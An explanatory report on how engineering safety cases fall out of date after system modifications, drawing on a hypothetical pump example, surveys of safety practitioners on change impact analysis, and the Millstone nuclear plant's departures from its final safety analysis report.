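# Keeping safety cases current when systems are modified: the record of aviation, defence, rail, nuclear and offshore industry

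## What a safety case is and how modifications put it out of date

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a hazardous system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice began in the British nuclear industry in the 1950s. British law and military regulations now require operators of nuclear sites, offshore installations and military aircraft to have a safety case.

*Safety cases*, the guidance that the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reissued to its inspectors in June 2026, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, to justify nuclear safety" at each stage of an installation's life. A safety case has three parts. Claims are assertions that the writer can show to be true with appropriate confidence, for instance that reactor fuel will hold in its fission products during normal running and foreseeable faults. Evidence is the facts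 that support the claims, such as calculations, experimental results, operating records and data on human performance. Arguments are the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims.

The writers must also state their assumptions and any limits on the case's validity. The plant's operating rules, maintenance schedule, operating instructions and training requirements come from the finished case. ONR regards the dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for safety, as the owner and prime user of the case. The dutyholder's staff run the plant using numbers from the case, so an out-of-date case can affect the plant's operation.

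The definition of a safety case in the UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* covers a system's safety only "for a given application in a given environment". If the same aircraft is used for a different kind of mission, someone has to check the argument again. The manual also distinguishes the safety case, which is the argument and all its supporting material, from the safety case report, which is a summary at one point in time.

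Not every industry works this way. In *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, Penny, Eaton and colleagues compare goal-based and prescriptive rules using the example of a cliff. A goal-based rule requires the owner to stop people falling over the edge, by whatever means, while a prescriptive rule requires a rail one metre high. Safety cases are used mainly under goal-based regulation, where the operator, who knows the system best, has to argue that it is safe. Britain extended this approach to the offshore industry in 1992, after the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people.

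In US nuclear power and in civil aviation, companies show instead that they comply with a licence or certificate. A US nuclear licensee describes its plant and safety analysis in a final safety analysis report, which it must keep up to date. In commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each argue that their own part is safe, and no single operator owns a safety case for the whole. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this works because airliners fly in a stable, well-understood setting.

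The two kinds of rule are not always used separately. Britain and Australia use both offshore, as Peter Wilkinson points out in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, his review of a critical paper by the engineer Nancy Leveson. Wilkinson regulated North Sea platforms for the British government in the 1990s. The two regimes also share a weakness. In each, the regulator has accepted a description of a system, and if the real system departs from that description, the acceptance does not cover it.

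### A faster pump

A hypothetical chemical works has a solvent tank that holds 10,000 litres. A pump fills it at 100 litres a minute. At 8,000 litres an alarm sounds, and an operator walks to the pump house and switches the pump off by hand. The safety case contains the claim that the operator will always stop the pump before the tank overflows. The argument is that the last 2,000 litres take 20 minutes to fill, and the slowest operator in a drill before the tank entered service took 12 minutes to stop the pump, which leaves eight minutes to spare.

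Years later the pump wears out and the maintenance department replaces it with a newer, better model, which delivers 250 litres a minute. The last 2,000 litres now take eight minutes, but the slowest operator still takes 12 minutes.

| Part of the case | As accepted | With the new pump |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | An operator can always stop the pump before the tank overflows | False for any operator who takes more than 8 minutes |
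| Assumption | The pump delivers no more than 100 litres a minute | False: it delivers 250 |
| Test result | The slowest drill ended with room for another 800 litres | The same 12 minutes would end with 1,000 litres on the floor |
| Operating limit | Set the alarm no higher than 8,000 litres | Too high: 20 minutes' warning now requires an alarm at 5,000 litres |

The drill record is still accurate, because the walk still takes 12 minutes, but it no longer supports the claim. The assumption about the pump's speed would have shown the problem, but quite possibly nobody wrote it down. Kelly and McDermid drew on conversations with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce for *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, a 1999 paper that later researchers still build on. They found that many safety cases left their assumptions implicit, so tracing the effect of a change took "a significant amount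 of detective work".

In change impact analysis, engineers work out which safety claims and evidence a proposed change affects, and what they must redo. They may need to add, modify or revoke evidence, according to *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016). For the pump, a competent analysis should catch all four rows of the table before anyone orders the part. Beyond the table, it should also check whether the tank's vent is wide enough to let air escape two and a half times as fast, whether the backup generator can carry the larger motor, and whether the training notes still give operators 20 minutes.

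Kelly and McDermid call this spread of consequences a ripple effect. They divide the work into a damage phase, in which engineers find what the change has undermined, and a recovery phase, in which they repair it. The repair can cause further damage. If the works lowers the alarm to 5,000 litres but operators normally fill the tank to 7,000, the alarm will sound on every fill. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in a train cab that sounds so often unnecessarily that drivers cancel it by reflex. The works would have restored its 20 minutes but could no longer assume that operators will respond to the alarm. An automatic cut-off might be a better repair, though it would need its own claim and tests.

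Some changes do no harm. A pump running at 150 litres a minute would have left 13 minutes and 20 seconds, still more than 12. The spare time in the original argument would have covered the difference, though the engineers would still have had to correct the assumption. Kelly and McDermid's method therefore marks every part of the argument that a change might affect and leaves an engineer to decide which parts it does affect, preferably with a written reason for each "no effect". Cârlan, Gallina and Soima's *Safety Case Maintenance* reviewed 26 computer-aided methods published between 2000 and 2020 and found that existing methods generally flag more than the change has affected. It also found that safety standards in several industries require an up-to-date case without giving a concrete technique for keeping it so, and that engineers in practice update it by hand.

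Impact analysis deals with one proposed change. Configuration management is the wider discipline of keeping the physical system, its design documents and its safety documents in agreement as changes are made. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that publishes nuclear safety standards, gives the main reason for it in *Application of Configuration Management in Nuclear Power Plants* (2010): without it, a plant may lose the ability to perform a safety action when it needs one. The agency adds that correcting the resulting errors often takes considerably more effort than preventing them.

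### Three ways a case goes stale

The pump is an example of the most familiar way a safety case goes out of date, in which the system changes but nobody updates the document. This can happen gradually. The IAEA describes plants where, after several years of operation, modification and maintenance, managers can no longer be confident that the documents match the plant, or that anyone has considered the combined effect of all the modifications.

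A safety case can also be revised without any change in practice. The safety engineers at the chemical works might hear about the new pump, redo the calculations and issue a revised case with an alarm limit of 5,000 litres, but nobody resets the alarm. An auditor who reads only the documents will find nothing wrong. ONR lists this among the symptoms of a poor case, describing it as key safety measures that the dutyholder has not implemented and that are not reflected in how the plant runs.

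A case can also go out of date when nobody has modified the plant or the paperwork, because the plant is used differently, has aged or is better understood. The works might start leaving one operator to cover two buildings at night, so that the 12-minute walk becomes 20. The tank might corrode. Records might show that the alarm fails more often than its maker predicted. Kelly and McDermid mention Britain's Magnox reactors, whose operators wanted to run them beyond the lifetime that the original case assumed. Such changes are awkward to manage because nobody submits a modification request for them.

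All of these differ from a safety case that was wrong on the day it took effect. If the tank had only ever held 9,000 litres, the operator would have had ten minutes even with the old pump, and the claim would have been false from the start. Better control of modifications would not have helped, since nobody had modified anything. The remedy for that sort of error is to challenge the case more rigorously before accepting it.

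In practice the line is hard to draw. Kelly and McDermid work through the example of a reactor shutdown system that must respond within five seconds. The engineers' analysis gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, but after the regulator had accepted the safety case, they discovered a flaw in the analysis tool. The analysis had been unsound from the start and only the engineers' knowledge had changed, yet the claim may well have been true throughout, since separate tests had measured 2.4 seconds. Missing records make the line even harder to draw. According to the IAEA, suppliers of complete "turn-key" nuclear plants often did not hand over all the design documents. An inspector who finds a mismatch at such a plant decades later may be unable to tell whether the plant has changed since it was built or never matched its drawings.

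### The two usual remedies

One remedy is to update the case at each change. The dutyholder puts every proposed modification through a formal procedure, analyses its impact, and revises the safety documents along with the hardware. ONR expects the dutyholder to use the same procedure to update operating rules, instructions, maintenance and training. The chemical works missed this step when nobody reset the alarm.

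The other is periodic review, in which the dutyholder re-examines the whole system and its safety case on a schedule, typically every ten years at British nuclear sites. Reviewers check whether the documents are still valid, what condition the equipment is in, and how standards and knowledge have changed since the last review. ONR lets dutyholders do much of this work as a rolling programme over the ten years, as long as they bring it together at the end.

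A safety case needs both day-to-day updating and periodic review. The 150-litre pump was harmless because it left 13 minutes and 20 seconds for a 12-minute walk. Suppose the works also moves its control room, which makes the walk 14 minutes. That would be harmless with the old pump, which left 20 minutes. If two teams each check their own change against the original case, both will approve, and the tank will overflow. A periodic review should find the problem, but perhaps nine years late. ONR notes that the size of a review depends partly on how well the dutyholder has kept the documents up to date between reviews.

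### Why nobody knows how often it happens

Nobody appears to have surveyed a random sample of safety cases to estimate how often they go out of date. A good survey would involve checking a few hundred cases against the plants they describe, on site, and counting the mismatches. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, asked the broader question of whether safety cases improve safety at all, and the obstacles they list apply here too: few cases are public, companies cannot share their data, controlled studies do not exist, and the research is slow and labour-intensive. Much of the available evidence is self-report and anecdote.

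It is also hard to decide which mismatches to count. A nuclear safety case runs to many documents, and some of its drawings are probably out of date. A mismatch matters when it leaves a claim without support. Deciding whether it does takes the same engineering judgement as an impact analysis, so two people counting honestly could reach very different totals.

All the available evidence is biased. Inspectors tend to go where the hazard is greatest or where they already suspect trouble, so bad safety cases are probably more common among those they examine than among all safety cases. Accident inquiries are even more biased. Investigators spend months on a single case and can show in detail how it went wrong, but they only investigate systems that have failed. Wilkinson observes that major accidents are rare, that it is hard to separate the safety case's effect from everything else that influenced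 events, and that it is hard to prove a case prevented an accident.

The nuclear industry has one figure, from IAEA's *Configuration management in nuclear power plants* (2003), which says that on average 25% of the events in the agency's incident reporting system "could be caused by configuration errors or deficiencies". The figure is old, and because it is a share of reported events, it doesn't measure how many plants did not match their documents. A configuration error also need not involve the safety case.

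The remaining option is to survey practitioners. De la Vara and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn groups, two mailing lists and their own contacts, and obtained 97 usable responses. They acknowledge that the sample was not random, and they declined to estimate how many practitioners there are. The survey's percentages are shares of respondents and cannot be converted into shares of safety cases.

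## What surveys of practitioners show about updating safety cases

De la Vara and colleagues aimed their questionnaire at people who provide, check or request safety evidence, such as test engineers, independent assessors and certification staff. It had 23 questions, took about 20 minutes, and was open from 21 November 2013 to 11 January 2014. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had done a larger study of how industry manages safety evidence or analyses the impact of changes to safety-critical systems.

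Of the 129 people who responded, 28 filled in only the background section. The researchers excluded these and four more responses that they judged careless from signs such as contradictory answers. The remaining 97 respondents worked in 16 industries and 28 countries, and together named 47 safety standards.

De la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2014) break the sample down further in *Survey on Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis in Practice*, the technical report behind the paper. Aerospace supplied 35 respondents, the car industry 13, railways 11, avionics nine, defence six, oil and gas three and nuclear power two. Most respondents (58) had done this kind of work for at least five years. LinkedIn groups brought in 46 respondents and personal invitations 34. People who join a LinkedIn group about a safety standard and then spend 20 minutes on a questionnaire probably care more about the subject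 than their colleagues do.

Fifty-five of the respondents worked for companies that develop finished systems, and only one worked for an organisation that uses them. The survey therefore contains almost nothing from dutyholders, who may have to keep a safety case current for decades after the developer delivers the system.

Respondents had also analysed changes more often during development than during maintenance. About half (51%) had analysed the impact of changes to a new system during its development in most or all of their projects. Only 23% had done so as often for changes during maintenance, and 24% had never analysed maintenance changes. Many of the changes in the survey therefore happened before anyone had accepted a safety case, whereas the pump at the chemical works was replaced years afterwards.

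### Do changes reach the safety case?

The survey's best-known result on safety cases comes from comparing the answers to two questions about 14 kinds of evidence, including requirements, source code, test specifications and safety cases themselves. Respondents reported how often a change to each kind had led to an impact analysis, and how often changes to the body of evidence had affected each kind. They chose from "never", "few projects", "some projects", "most projects" and "every project".

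The median respondent said that changes to requirements, designs, source code, test specifications, safety analyses and traceability records had each led to an impact analysis in "most projects". (A traceability record links items, such as a requirement and the test that checks it.) But the median respondent said that changes had affected safety cases in only "some projects". Of the 73 people who answered for safety cases, 21 (28.8%) said this had happened never or in few projects. De la Vara and colleagues thought the difference odd, because a safety case consists largely of references to other documents and so should change about as often as those documents do.

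The researchers also calculated rank correlations between the answers. A coefficient near 1 means that respondents who reported one thing more often also tended to report the other more often, and a coefficient near 0 means that the two sets of answers had little relation. They called coefficients above 0.59 strong. For example, respondents who often analysed the impact of changes to requirements also tended to say that changes often affected source code (0.64). But how often respondents analysed the impact of changes to any kind of evidence did not correlate strongly with how often they said that changes affected safety cases.

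De la Vara and colleagues took these results as a sign that many practitioners "might not be adequately managing safety case evolution", and believed they were the first to show this empirically. The full answers make that conclusion look less certain. The table below covers nine of the 14 kinds of evidence. The first two columns of figures give the share of respondents who answered "most projects" or "every project". The last column gives the share who said they traced the effects of a change to that kind of evidence entirely by hand.

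| Kind of evidence | A change to it led to an impact analysis | Changes to the evidence affected it | Entirely manual analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 62% | 45% | 40% |
| Traceability records | 55% | 39% | 25% |
| Source code | 54% | 49% | 32% |
| Design specifications | 54% | 41% | 42% |
| Safety analyses | 54% | 42% | 41% |
| Test specifications | 52% | 49% | 39% |
| Results of reviews and inspections | 41% | 51% | 56% |
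| Safety cases | 40% | 48% | 56% |
| Assumptions and operating conditions | 36% | 30% | 68% |

Safety cases ranked fourth of the 14 kinds of evidence on the question of what changes had affected, ahead of requirements and designs. Nine of the 14 had the same median, "some projects", and the median for safety cases would have been higher if two more people had answered "most projects" instead of "some". Respondents gave lower answers to this question than to the other for almost every kind of evidence, and the figure was higher only for safety cases and the results of reviews. The apparent neglect of safety cases comes from comparing answers about requirements on one question with answers about safety cases on the other.

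The missing correlations are a slightly better argument, since safety cases were the only kind of evidence with none. But only 26 of the 196 possible pairings were strongly correlated. In the answers about what changes had affected, safety cases did correlate with other evidence, with coefficients of 0.74 for safety analyses and 0.61 for both requirements and assumptions.

Some respondents may also have had no safety case to update, because civil aviation relies on certification instead. Of the 97 respondents, 44 came from aerospace or avionics, and respondents named DO-178, which covers airborne software, more often than any other standard. The questionnaire let people answer "I don't know" but gave no way to say that a project had no safety case, so someone who had written a safety case in one project out of five could truthfully have answered "few projects".

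### Three explanations that the survey cannot separate

De la Vara and colleagues suggested three reasons why changes to other evidence might not lead to changes in the safety case, of which only the third is a concern. First, the safety case may not have been written yet, as when engineers choose the 250-litre pump while the plant is still being designed. Second, the change may leave the safety case's claims true, as the claim about overflowing would be if they fitted the 150-litre pump. Third, the engineers may forget to update the safety case, for example when they fit the 250-litre pump years later.

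All three would produce the same answers on the questionnaire. Respondents did much of their impact analysis on new systems, which gives some indirect support to the idea that changes come before the safety case. But De la Vara and colleagues warn that engineers who write a safety case late in development are prone to confirmation bias, because by then they want the finished design to be safe. The answers do not show how many changes were harmless.

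Neglect is the hardest to detect because the researchers asked how often changes had "affected" safety cases. An engineer who knew that a new pump had invalidated a safety case, and that nobody had revised it, could reasonably answer that the change had affected it. A company with many outdated safety cases might therefore report a high figure.

So the survey measured how often people recalled changes affecting safety cases, not what share of safety cases are out of date. To tell the three explanations apart, a researcher would have to decide independently which of a set of past changes should have prompted an update to the safety case, then check whether anyone had made that update.

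### Mostly by hand

The survey is more informative about how people do the work. De la Vara and colleagues offered respondents five levels of automation. The lowest was "fully manual", where engineers read documents and ask colleagues. At the middle level, a tool suggests what a change might have affected and a person confirms it. At the highest, the tool determines the effects without human confirmation. For safety cases, 41 of 73 respondents (56.1%) chose "fully manual" and one chose the highest level. For assumptions and operating conditions, 49 of 72 (68.1%) chose "fully manual", the highest share for any kind of evidence.

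These figures are for tracing the effects of a change that starts in the safety case or the assumptions. When a pump or a line of code changes and someone has to work out how that affects the safety case, the figures for designs and source code are more relevant, and they are lower. The figure for assumptions is still troubling, because de la Vara and colleagues blame poorly managed changes to assumptions for the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

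Respondents named 98 different tools, but only 23 of the 84 who answered this part named one for safety cases. Ten of those 23 used tools built by their own companies, four used Microsoft Word, and three used ASCE, a commercial safety case editor. By comparison, 28 respondents used the commercial tool DOORS to trace changes to requirements.

De la Vara and colleagues plausibly regard manual work as slow and error-prone, but they did not test this. Respondents with more automation were only slightly less likely to complain about their tools (average correlation −0.15).

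The researchers also took 13 difficulties from earlier literature and asked how often respondents had met each one. Ninety people answered. Ranked by the share who met them in most or all projects, the difficulties were:

| Difficulty | Most or every project |
|---|---|
| Insufficient tool support | 50% |
| Estimating how much effort a change will take | 47% |
| Vast number of items to trace | 41% |
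| Traceability too coarse to show a change's consequences | 38% |
| Too little traceability to show a change's consequences | 37% |
| Determining a change's effect on system safety | 33% |
| Long time needed to evaluate the consequences | 32% |
| No systematic process | 31% |
| Assessing the system-level effect of reusing a component | 22% |
| Unclear meaning of traceability links | 22% |
| Assessors not confident that the company had managed a change properly | 20% |
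| Deciding whether a component can be reused | 18% |
| Traceability more detailed than necessary | 16% |

A third of respondents regularly had trouble determining how a change affects safety, the purpose of impact analysis. All but four had this trouble at least occasionally.

Respondents with more experience reported meeting these difficulties slightly less often. The correlations between experience and frequency ranged from −0.32 to −0.10, with an average of −0.19. De la Vara and colleagues concluded that experience rarely makes the difficulties go away. The correlations might also be weak because companies give the hardest changes to their most experienced people, or because it takes some experience to notice that a traceability record is incomplete.

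Tools were less prominent when 76 respondents suggested improvements in their own words. Fifty-one asked for better information, such as clearer traceability, guidance and training, while 35 wanted better processes and 27 wanted better tools. Only three mentioned safety cases. Under other difficulties, respondents described pressure to meet deadlines, too few competent staff, and managers who did not understand the risks.

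An earlier survey of 52 practitioners in 15 countries and 11 industries also found that people mostly managed changes to evidence by hand. Nair, De La Vara and colleagues (2015) concluded from it, in *Evidence management for compliance of critical systems with safety standards*, that industry would benefit from more tools for collecting and handling evidence. The agreement between the two surveys is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because De La Vara worked on both and the later survey invited people from the earlier one who had agreed to a follow-up.

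### What an impact analysis costs in hours

Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, studied one company that makes industrial control systems. Hundreds of engineers around the world work on its software, which has evolved since the 1980s and has more than a million lines of code. The researchers interviewed 14 people, ten of whom write code, from a team in Sweden and a team in India.

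Before committing a code change, a developer at this company fills in an impact analysis report with 12 questions. They include whether the problem is safety-critical, which code modules the change touches, which documents need revising, which tests are needed and how long the correction will take. When development of a release ends, the company presents a safety case to an external assessor, and the accumulated reports are a crucial part of it. This order fits the suggestion that many changes come before the safety case. A little surprisingly, none of the 12 questions is about which claims in the safety case the change might undermine. A developer could list the safety case among the documents to revise, but would have to think of it unprompted.

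Borg and colleagues estimate that a developer does about one impact analysis a week and spends one to two hours on each, or 50 to 100 hours a year. At that rate, a company with 100 such developers would spend 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year. One senior engineer's rule of thumb was that the analysis takes 10% of the time needed to resolve an issue, or about four hours for an issue that takes a week.

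The estimate may be low. Twelve of the interviewees gave figures for how long an average analysis takes:

- two said less than an hour, one of them five minutes
- three said one to two hours
- four said four to six hours
- three said one to two days

The middle answer is four to six hours per analysis, so one analysis a week would take 200 to 300 hours a year. But a senior engineer in Sweden thought that a typical developer analysed only 20 bug fixes a year, which would take 80 to 120 hours. The true average could be anywhere from 80 to 300 hours.

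Part of the spread comes from disagreement about what to count. Developers have to understand a fault before they can fix it, which can mean setting up a test environment and stepping through the code. Some interviewees counted this work as impact analysis and others did not. One senior developer said that it would take almost as long without the formal analysis. If so, dropping the reports would save the company much less than the estimate suggests. The hours also exclude any retesting and rewriting needed as a result of the analysis.

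The company's rules also affect the number. Early in a project, it does one comprehensive analysis for a bundle of new features. Once the code is complete, every bug fix needs its own analysis, and developers may do one almost every day.

Borg and colleagues tried to replace these recollections with data from the company's issue tracker. They measured the time between a developer receiving an issue and submitting the first report, but the developers said this mostly reflected how many other things they were working on. They also counted later edits to each report as a sign of how hard it had been. Some interviewees thought this was reasonable, but others said they were mostly fixing typos. One complained that the tracker closed in under five minutes without saving, which encouraged people to submit in a hurry.

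Interviewees mentioned motivation more often than any other general difficulty. Senior staff struggled to persuade developers that the reports were worth writing, and one interviewee said that for some issues they were "just worthless stuff, done for the process". Another saw newcomers filling in answers just to move an issue along. A developer who took the reports seriously said "I am the judge", because nobody reviewed his answers and he could not check them himself. Senior engineers tended to value the analyses more, partly because they remembered fixes that had introduced new bugs.

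The interviewees had less trouble working out how a change affected the code than how it affected requirements, specifications and tests. A safety case is further removed from the code than any of these, so developers are probably even less likely to know how a change affects it. The interviews covered a single company, and one researcher did all the interviews and analysis to protect confidentiality.

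Researchers can study written reports instead of relying on practitioners' memories. According to de la Vara and colleagues, an earlier study by Borg and others examined more than 10,000 impact analysis reports from a power and automation company to identify the requirements, design specifications and test cases that engineers had linked to source code changes. The reports can show which documents engineers usually consider but not which ones they overlook, so they cannot identify safety cases that went out of date because engineers overlooked them.

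### Interviews about safety cases

Most participants in the studies so far discussed safety evidence in general. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, asked specifically about safety cases. They invited 45 people and nine agreed, including two developers, two safety analysts and two assessors from a US federal agency. After the interviews, participants rated the importance of seven difficulties. Managing change came second, behind the size of large safety cases, which makes them hard to navigate. With only nine people rating, one or two different opinions could have changed the order.

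The participants knew of no effective mechanism for carrying software changes through to the safety case. They blamed poor tools and companies' failure to make the safety case part of ordinary software development, which meant people dealt with changes ad hoc. Seven of the nine advised starting the safety case early and updating it often. Cheng and colleagues observe that the safety literature repeatedly recommends building the safety case into development from the start, but that companies rarely do so.

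In the newest of these studies, *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners from their own professional networks, 13 of them in North America. An assurance case has the same structure as a safety case but may also argue for other qualities, such as security. Twelve practitioners said they or their organisations prepared such cases to comply with a standard, regulation or contract. Six wanted a "live" case that they could update as the system changed. One of the six was still trying to persuade people to treat it as a live activity rather than a retrospective one, which suggests that many colleagues treated it as retrospective.

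It is hard to say how much has changed since de la Vara and colleagues closed their questionnaire in January 2014. Diagrams that lay out claims, arguments and evidence seem to have become more common. Diemert and colleagues report that practitioners surveyed by Nair and colleagues rarely used them, whereas 17 of their own 19 had, though the two groups came from different places and industries. Such diagrams ought to make it easier to see which claims rest on evidence that has changed. But Diemert and colleagues studied confidence in safety cases, not maintenance. They did not measure how often people update their cases or how much of that work they do by hand, so we cannot tell from their results whether the 56.1% has fallen.

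The study did find that practitioners are short of time. Thirteen of the 19 participants said that extra work discourages people from checking whether a safety case deserves confidence. One industrial case cited in the study has about 500 elements, and one participant said that asking people to examine every step of a large argument becomes labour-intensive. Re-examining every step after a change would presumably be labour-intensive too.

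One participant's company had been producing safety cases for each release of its product. When the team then looked for reasons to doubt its own claims, it found about 25 problems it had not seen before, around a dozen of which were hard to fix. The company would have looked exemplary if judged only by how often it updated its safety cases.

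## Millstone: a US nuclear plant that departed from its safety analysis report

The surveys depend on what practitioners remember. There is a better record for the Millstone nuclear power station in Connecticut, which a subsidiary of Northeast Utilities ran in the late 1990s. During that period, the station's owner, two engineering contractors and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compared two of its three reactors with their documents, system by system, and counted the mismatches.

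### The rules on changing a plant

A US reactor's closest equivalent to a safety case is its final safety analysis report (FSAR). The FSAR includes the plant's design basis, meaning the functions that the equipment must perform and the limits within which the licensee has shown it to be safe. Two federal regulations are meant to keep the FSAR and the plant in agreement.

One of them, 10 CFR 50.59, lets a licensee make some changes to the plant or procedures described in the FSAR without asking NRC first. In the 1990s a licensee needed a licence amendment for any change that altered the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence, or that raised an "unreviewed safety question". A change raised such a question if it might make an accident or equipment failure already analysed in the FSAR more likely or more harmful, if it might create a new type of accident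 or failure, or if it reduced a margin of safety on which the technical specifications were based. For other changes, the licensee had to keep a written evaluation explaining why no amendment was needed, and send NRC a periodic summary.

The other regulation, 10 CFR 50.71(e), requires the licensee to update the FSAR periodically. The update must include the effects of changes to the plant and procedures, along with any new safety analyses the NRC has requested.

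A licensee that neglects FSAR updates also weakens the 50.59 test, which compares each proposed change with the plant as the FSAR describes it. The test covers only what the FSAR describes. Hugh Thompson, then the NRC's acting executive director for operations, points out in *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* (1997) that older plants with less detailed FSARs have fewer features subject to the test.

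### Moving hot fuel too early

To refuel, operators shut the reactor down and move fuel into a pool of water. Used fuel keeps giving off heat, at a rate that falls over days and weeks, so the load on the pool's cooling system depends on how much fuel operators move and how long after shutdown they move it. Unit 1's FSAR covered two cases. In the normal case, operators moved part of the core 150 hours after shutdown, and the pool's own heat exchangers could remove the heat. In the "emergency" or "abnormal" case, they moved the whole core after 250 hours, and the reactor's shutdown cooling system was also needed. By a standard approximation, a core gives off about a fifth more heat at 150 hours than at 250.

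According to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999), operators at Unit 1 began moving the whole core before 250 hours had passed in ten refuelling outages between 1974 and 1991, and before 150 hours in seven of those ten. In another outage they moved part of the core before 150 hours. The company had not analysed whether the pool could take the extra heat. From 1980 operators also used the shutdown cooling system to help cool the pool without a written procedure.

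In most of these outages the fuel gave off more heat than the pool's own heat exchangers were designed to remove. The shutdown cooling system helped remove the heat, and the pool never exceeded its temperature limit of 150°F.

The company's critics objected to the routine removal of the whole core. NRC decided that this practice broke no rule and that the violation was starting the removal early without an analysis. It could not read the words "emergency" and "abnormal" as a promise to remove the whole core only rarely, and it encouraged the practice as a way of reducing risk during shutdowns. The company had also told NRC staff about the practice at a meeting in June 1988.

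Later that month the company asked for permission to store more fuel in the pool. The supporting analysis assumed waits of 150 and 250 hours, and nobody who prepared or reviewed the request asked whether operators waited that long. The waiting time was an assumption, like the pump's speed at the chemical works, but this time the company had written it down and sent it to the regulator.

Engineers call the gradual separation of a plant from its documents "design basis drift". The term fits Unit 1's refuelling badly, because operators broke the FSAR's assumption as early as the second refuelling outage, so the FSAR's description of refuelling was hardly ever right.

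George Galatis, an engineer at the company, questioned the practice in 1992. The company reported the problem to NRC in October 1993, but described a hypothetical case in which operators began at 150 hours. It left out the dates of seven outages in which they had begun even sooner. NRC recorded a minor violation but did not formally cite it. NRC later said it would have acted more severely if it had known the extent of the problem.

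In August 1995 NRC received a petition to shut Unit 1 down, and in March 1996 *Time* magazine put the story on its cover. By then Unit 1 had stopped for refuelling. Unit 2 had shut down in February, when the company found a possible design fault that could restrict emergency cooling water during an accident. Unit 3 shut down at the end of March. NRC then kept all three shut until the company could show that it had control of the plant.

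### What the company and the inspectors found

In December 1995 the NRC required the company to explain, under oath, how it would make sure Unit 1 ran in accordance with its licence and FSAR. The company set up a team to find out why the FSAR was inaccurate. The NRC (1996) sent the team's report to every US reactor licensee as Information Notice 96-17, so they could check for similar problems.

Some of the errors dated from 1986 and 1987, when the company issued an updated FSAR that contained mistakes and omissions, according to the summary in a letter that NRC (1996) published. The company's procedures for controlling designs and tracking commitments did not fully cover what the regulations required, and staff did not fully follow the procedures. Thompson's account of the same investigation adds that the FSAR would have become inaccurate even if staff had fully followed them.

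The team also found that the company did not think the FSAR had to be accurate. Managers had received repeated warnings about weaknesses in the FSAR and the design basis, through internal letters and events from 1985 to 1996. They had promised NRC in writing to correct these weaknesses, but their corrections were ineffective, incomplete or never made. So the survey finding that engineers lack tools and time explains only part of what happened at Millstone.

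NRC's inspectors also found problems with the hardware. According to NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997), the company's replacement of the steam generators at Unit 2 raised the peak pressure that the reactor building would reach in a severe pipe break. Operators could not switch on the hydrogen monitors until that pressure had fallen, which the company had told NRC in 1984 would take about three hours. With the new steam generators, it would take 24 hours. The change to one piece of equipment had undermined a claim about another, which is the ripple effect that Kelly and McDermid describe.

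Other mismatches were cruder. When the company refitted Unit 1's fuel pool in 1978 and again in 1988, its work instructions omitted a half-inch hole meant to stop water siphoning out of the pool. The plant ran without the hole until November 1995. At Unit 2, a calculation for a temporary support on a cooling-water tank used the wrong bolt sizes and omitted some earthquake loads. Workers had also installed the support with ropes and hoists that were not in the approved design. The debris screens in Unit 2's emergency cooling system let through larger pieces than the design allowed.

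In December 1997 NRC proposed a penalty of $2.1 million. The largest part, $1 million, was for failing to correct problems, many of which the company's own staff had already found. Another $500,000 was for poor engineering, $500,000 for breaches of the technical specifications, and $100,000 for quality assurance failures. NRC had also fined the company three times since 1993 for discriminating against employees who raised concerns.

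### Why NRC had not noticed

In November 1995 NRC's chairman asked the staff whether different oversight would have revealed Unit 1's departures from its FSAR sooner. Their review found that some NRC staff, like some licensees, did not clearly understand what a plant's design basis and licensing basis were. They had trouble finding the documents and did not always use them when inspecting plants or reviewing licence requests. NRC's inspector general also raised concerns, as it had in 1988, about how far the agency relied on information supplied by licensees.

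An inspector could check a pump, its maintenance records and its operators without comparing any of them with the FSAR. In January 1996, the NRC told all its inspectors for the first time to read the relevant parts of the FSAR before an inspection and check that the plant matched them.

NRC had known for some years that FSARs were incomplete. In 1991 the commissioners asked for volunteers to compile all the documents that made up a plant's licensing basis, to see whether this was worth requiring of every plant. No licensee volunteered, so the staff audited 14 plants instead. They reported in 1992 that the FSARs omitted most of the design bases and commitments that licensees had adopted after licensing, for instance in response to NRC bulletins. The staff still advised against requiring a compilation. They judged the licensees' methods of keeping and retrieving documents acceptable, provided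 that licensees watched certain weak points and NRC kept up its oversight.

Thompson accepts that neither NRC nor the industry had used 50.71(e) to add new design bases to FSARs. A licensee could therefore file its updates on time and satisfy NRC, even though its FSAR omitted much of what the licensee had promised since the plant opened.

### Rebuilding the design basis

In August 1996 NRC ordered the company to have independent engineers check its repairs before any unit restarted. The company first reviewed all 88 systems at Unit 3 that were important to safety or risk, to re-establish the design basis and correct the mismatches. The engineering firm Sargent & Lundy then examined 15 of them in detail. NRC and a state advisory council chose the 15, so the company could not select the systems where its own work was best.

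Callan (1998), in *Remaining Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 3*, describes two further checks by Sargent & Lundy. The firm examined the critical characteristics of 22 systems needed to limit the consequences of accidents. It also reviewed about 300 past changes that the plant's operator had made outside its main design process, such as redrawing a diagram or altering the setting at which an alarm sounds. Small changes like these can escape the scrutiny that installing a new pump would get.

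A second firm, Parsons, did the same job at Unit 2. The table combines Callan's figures with later ones from *Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 2* (Travers, 1999).

| | Unit 3 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems the company reviewed | 88 | 63 |
| Systems the contractor examined in detail | 15 | 11 |
| Contractor's engineering hours | about 160,000 | about 223,500 |
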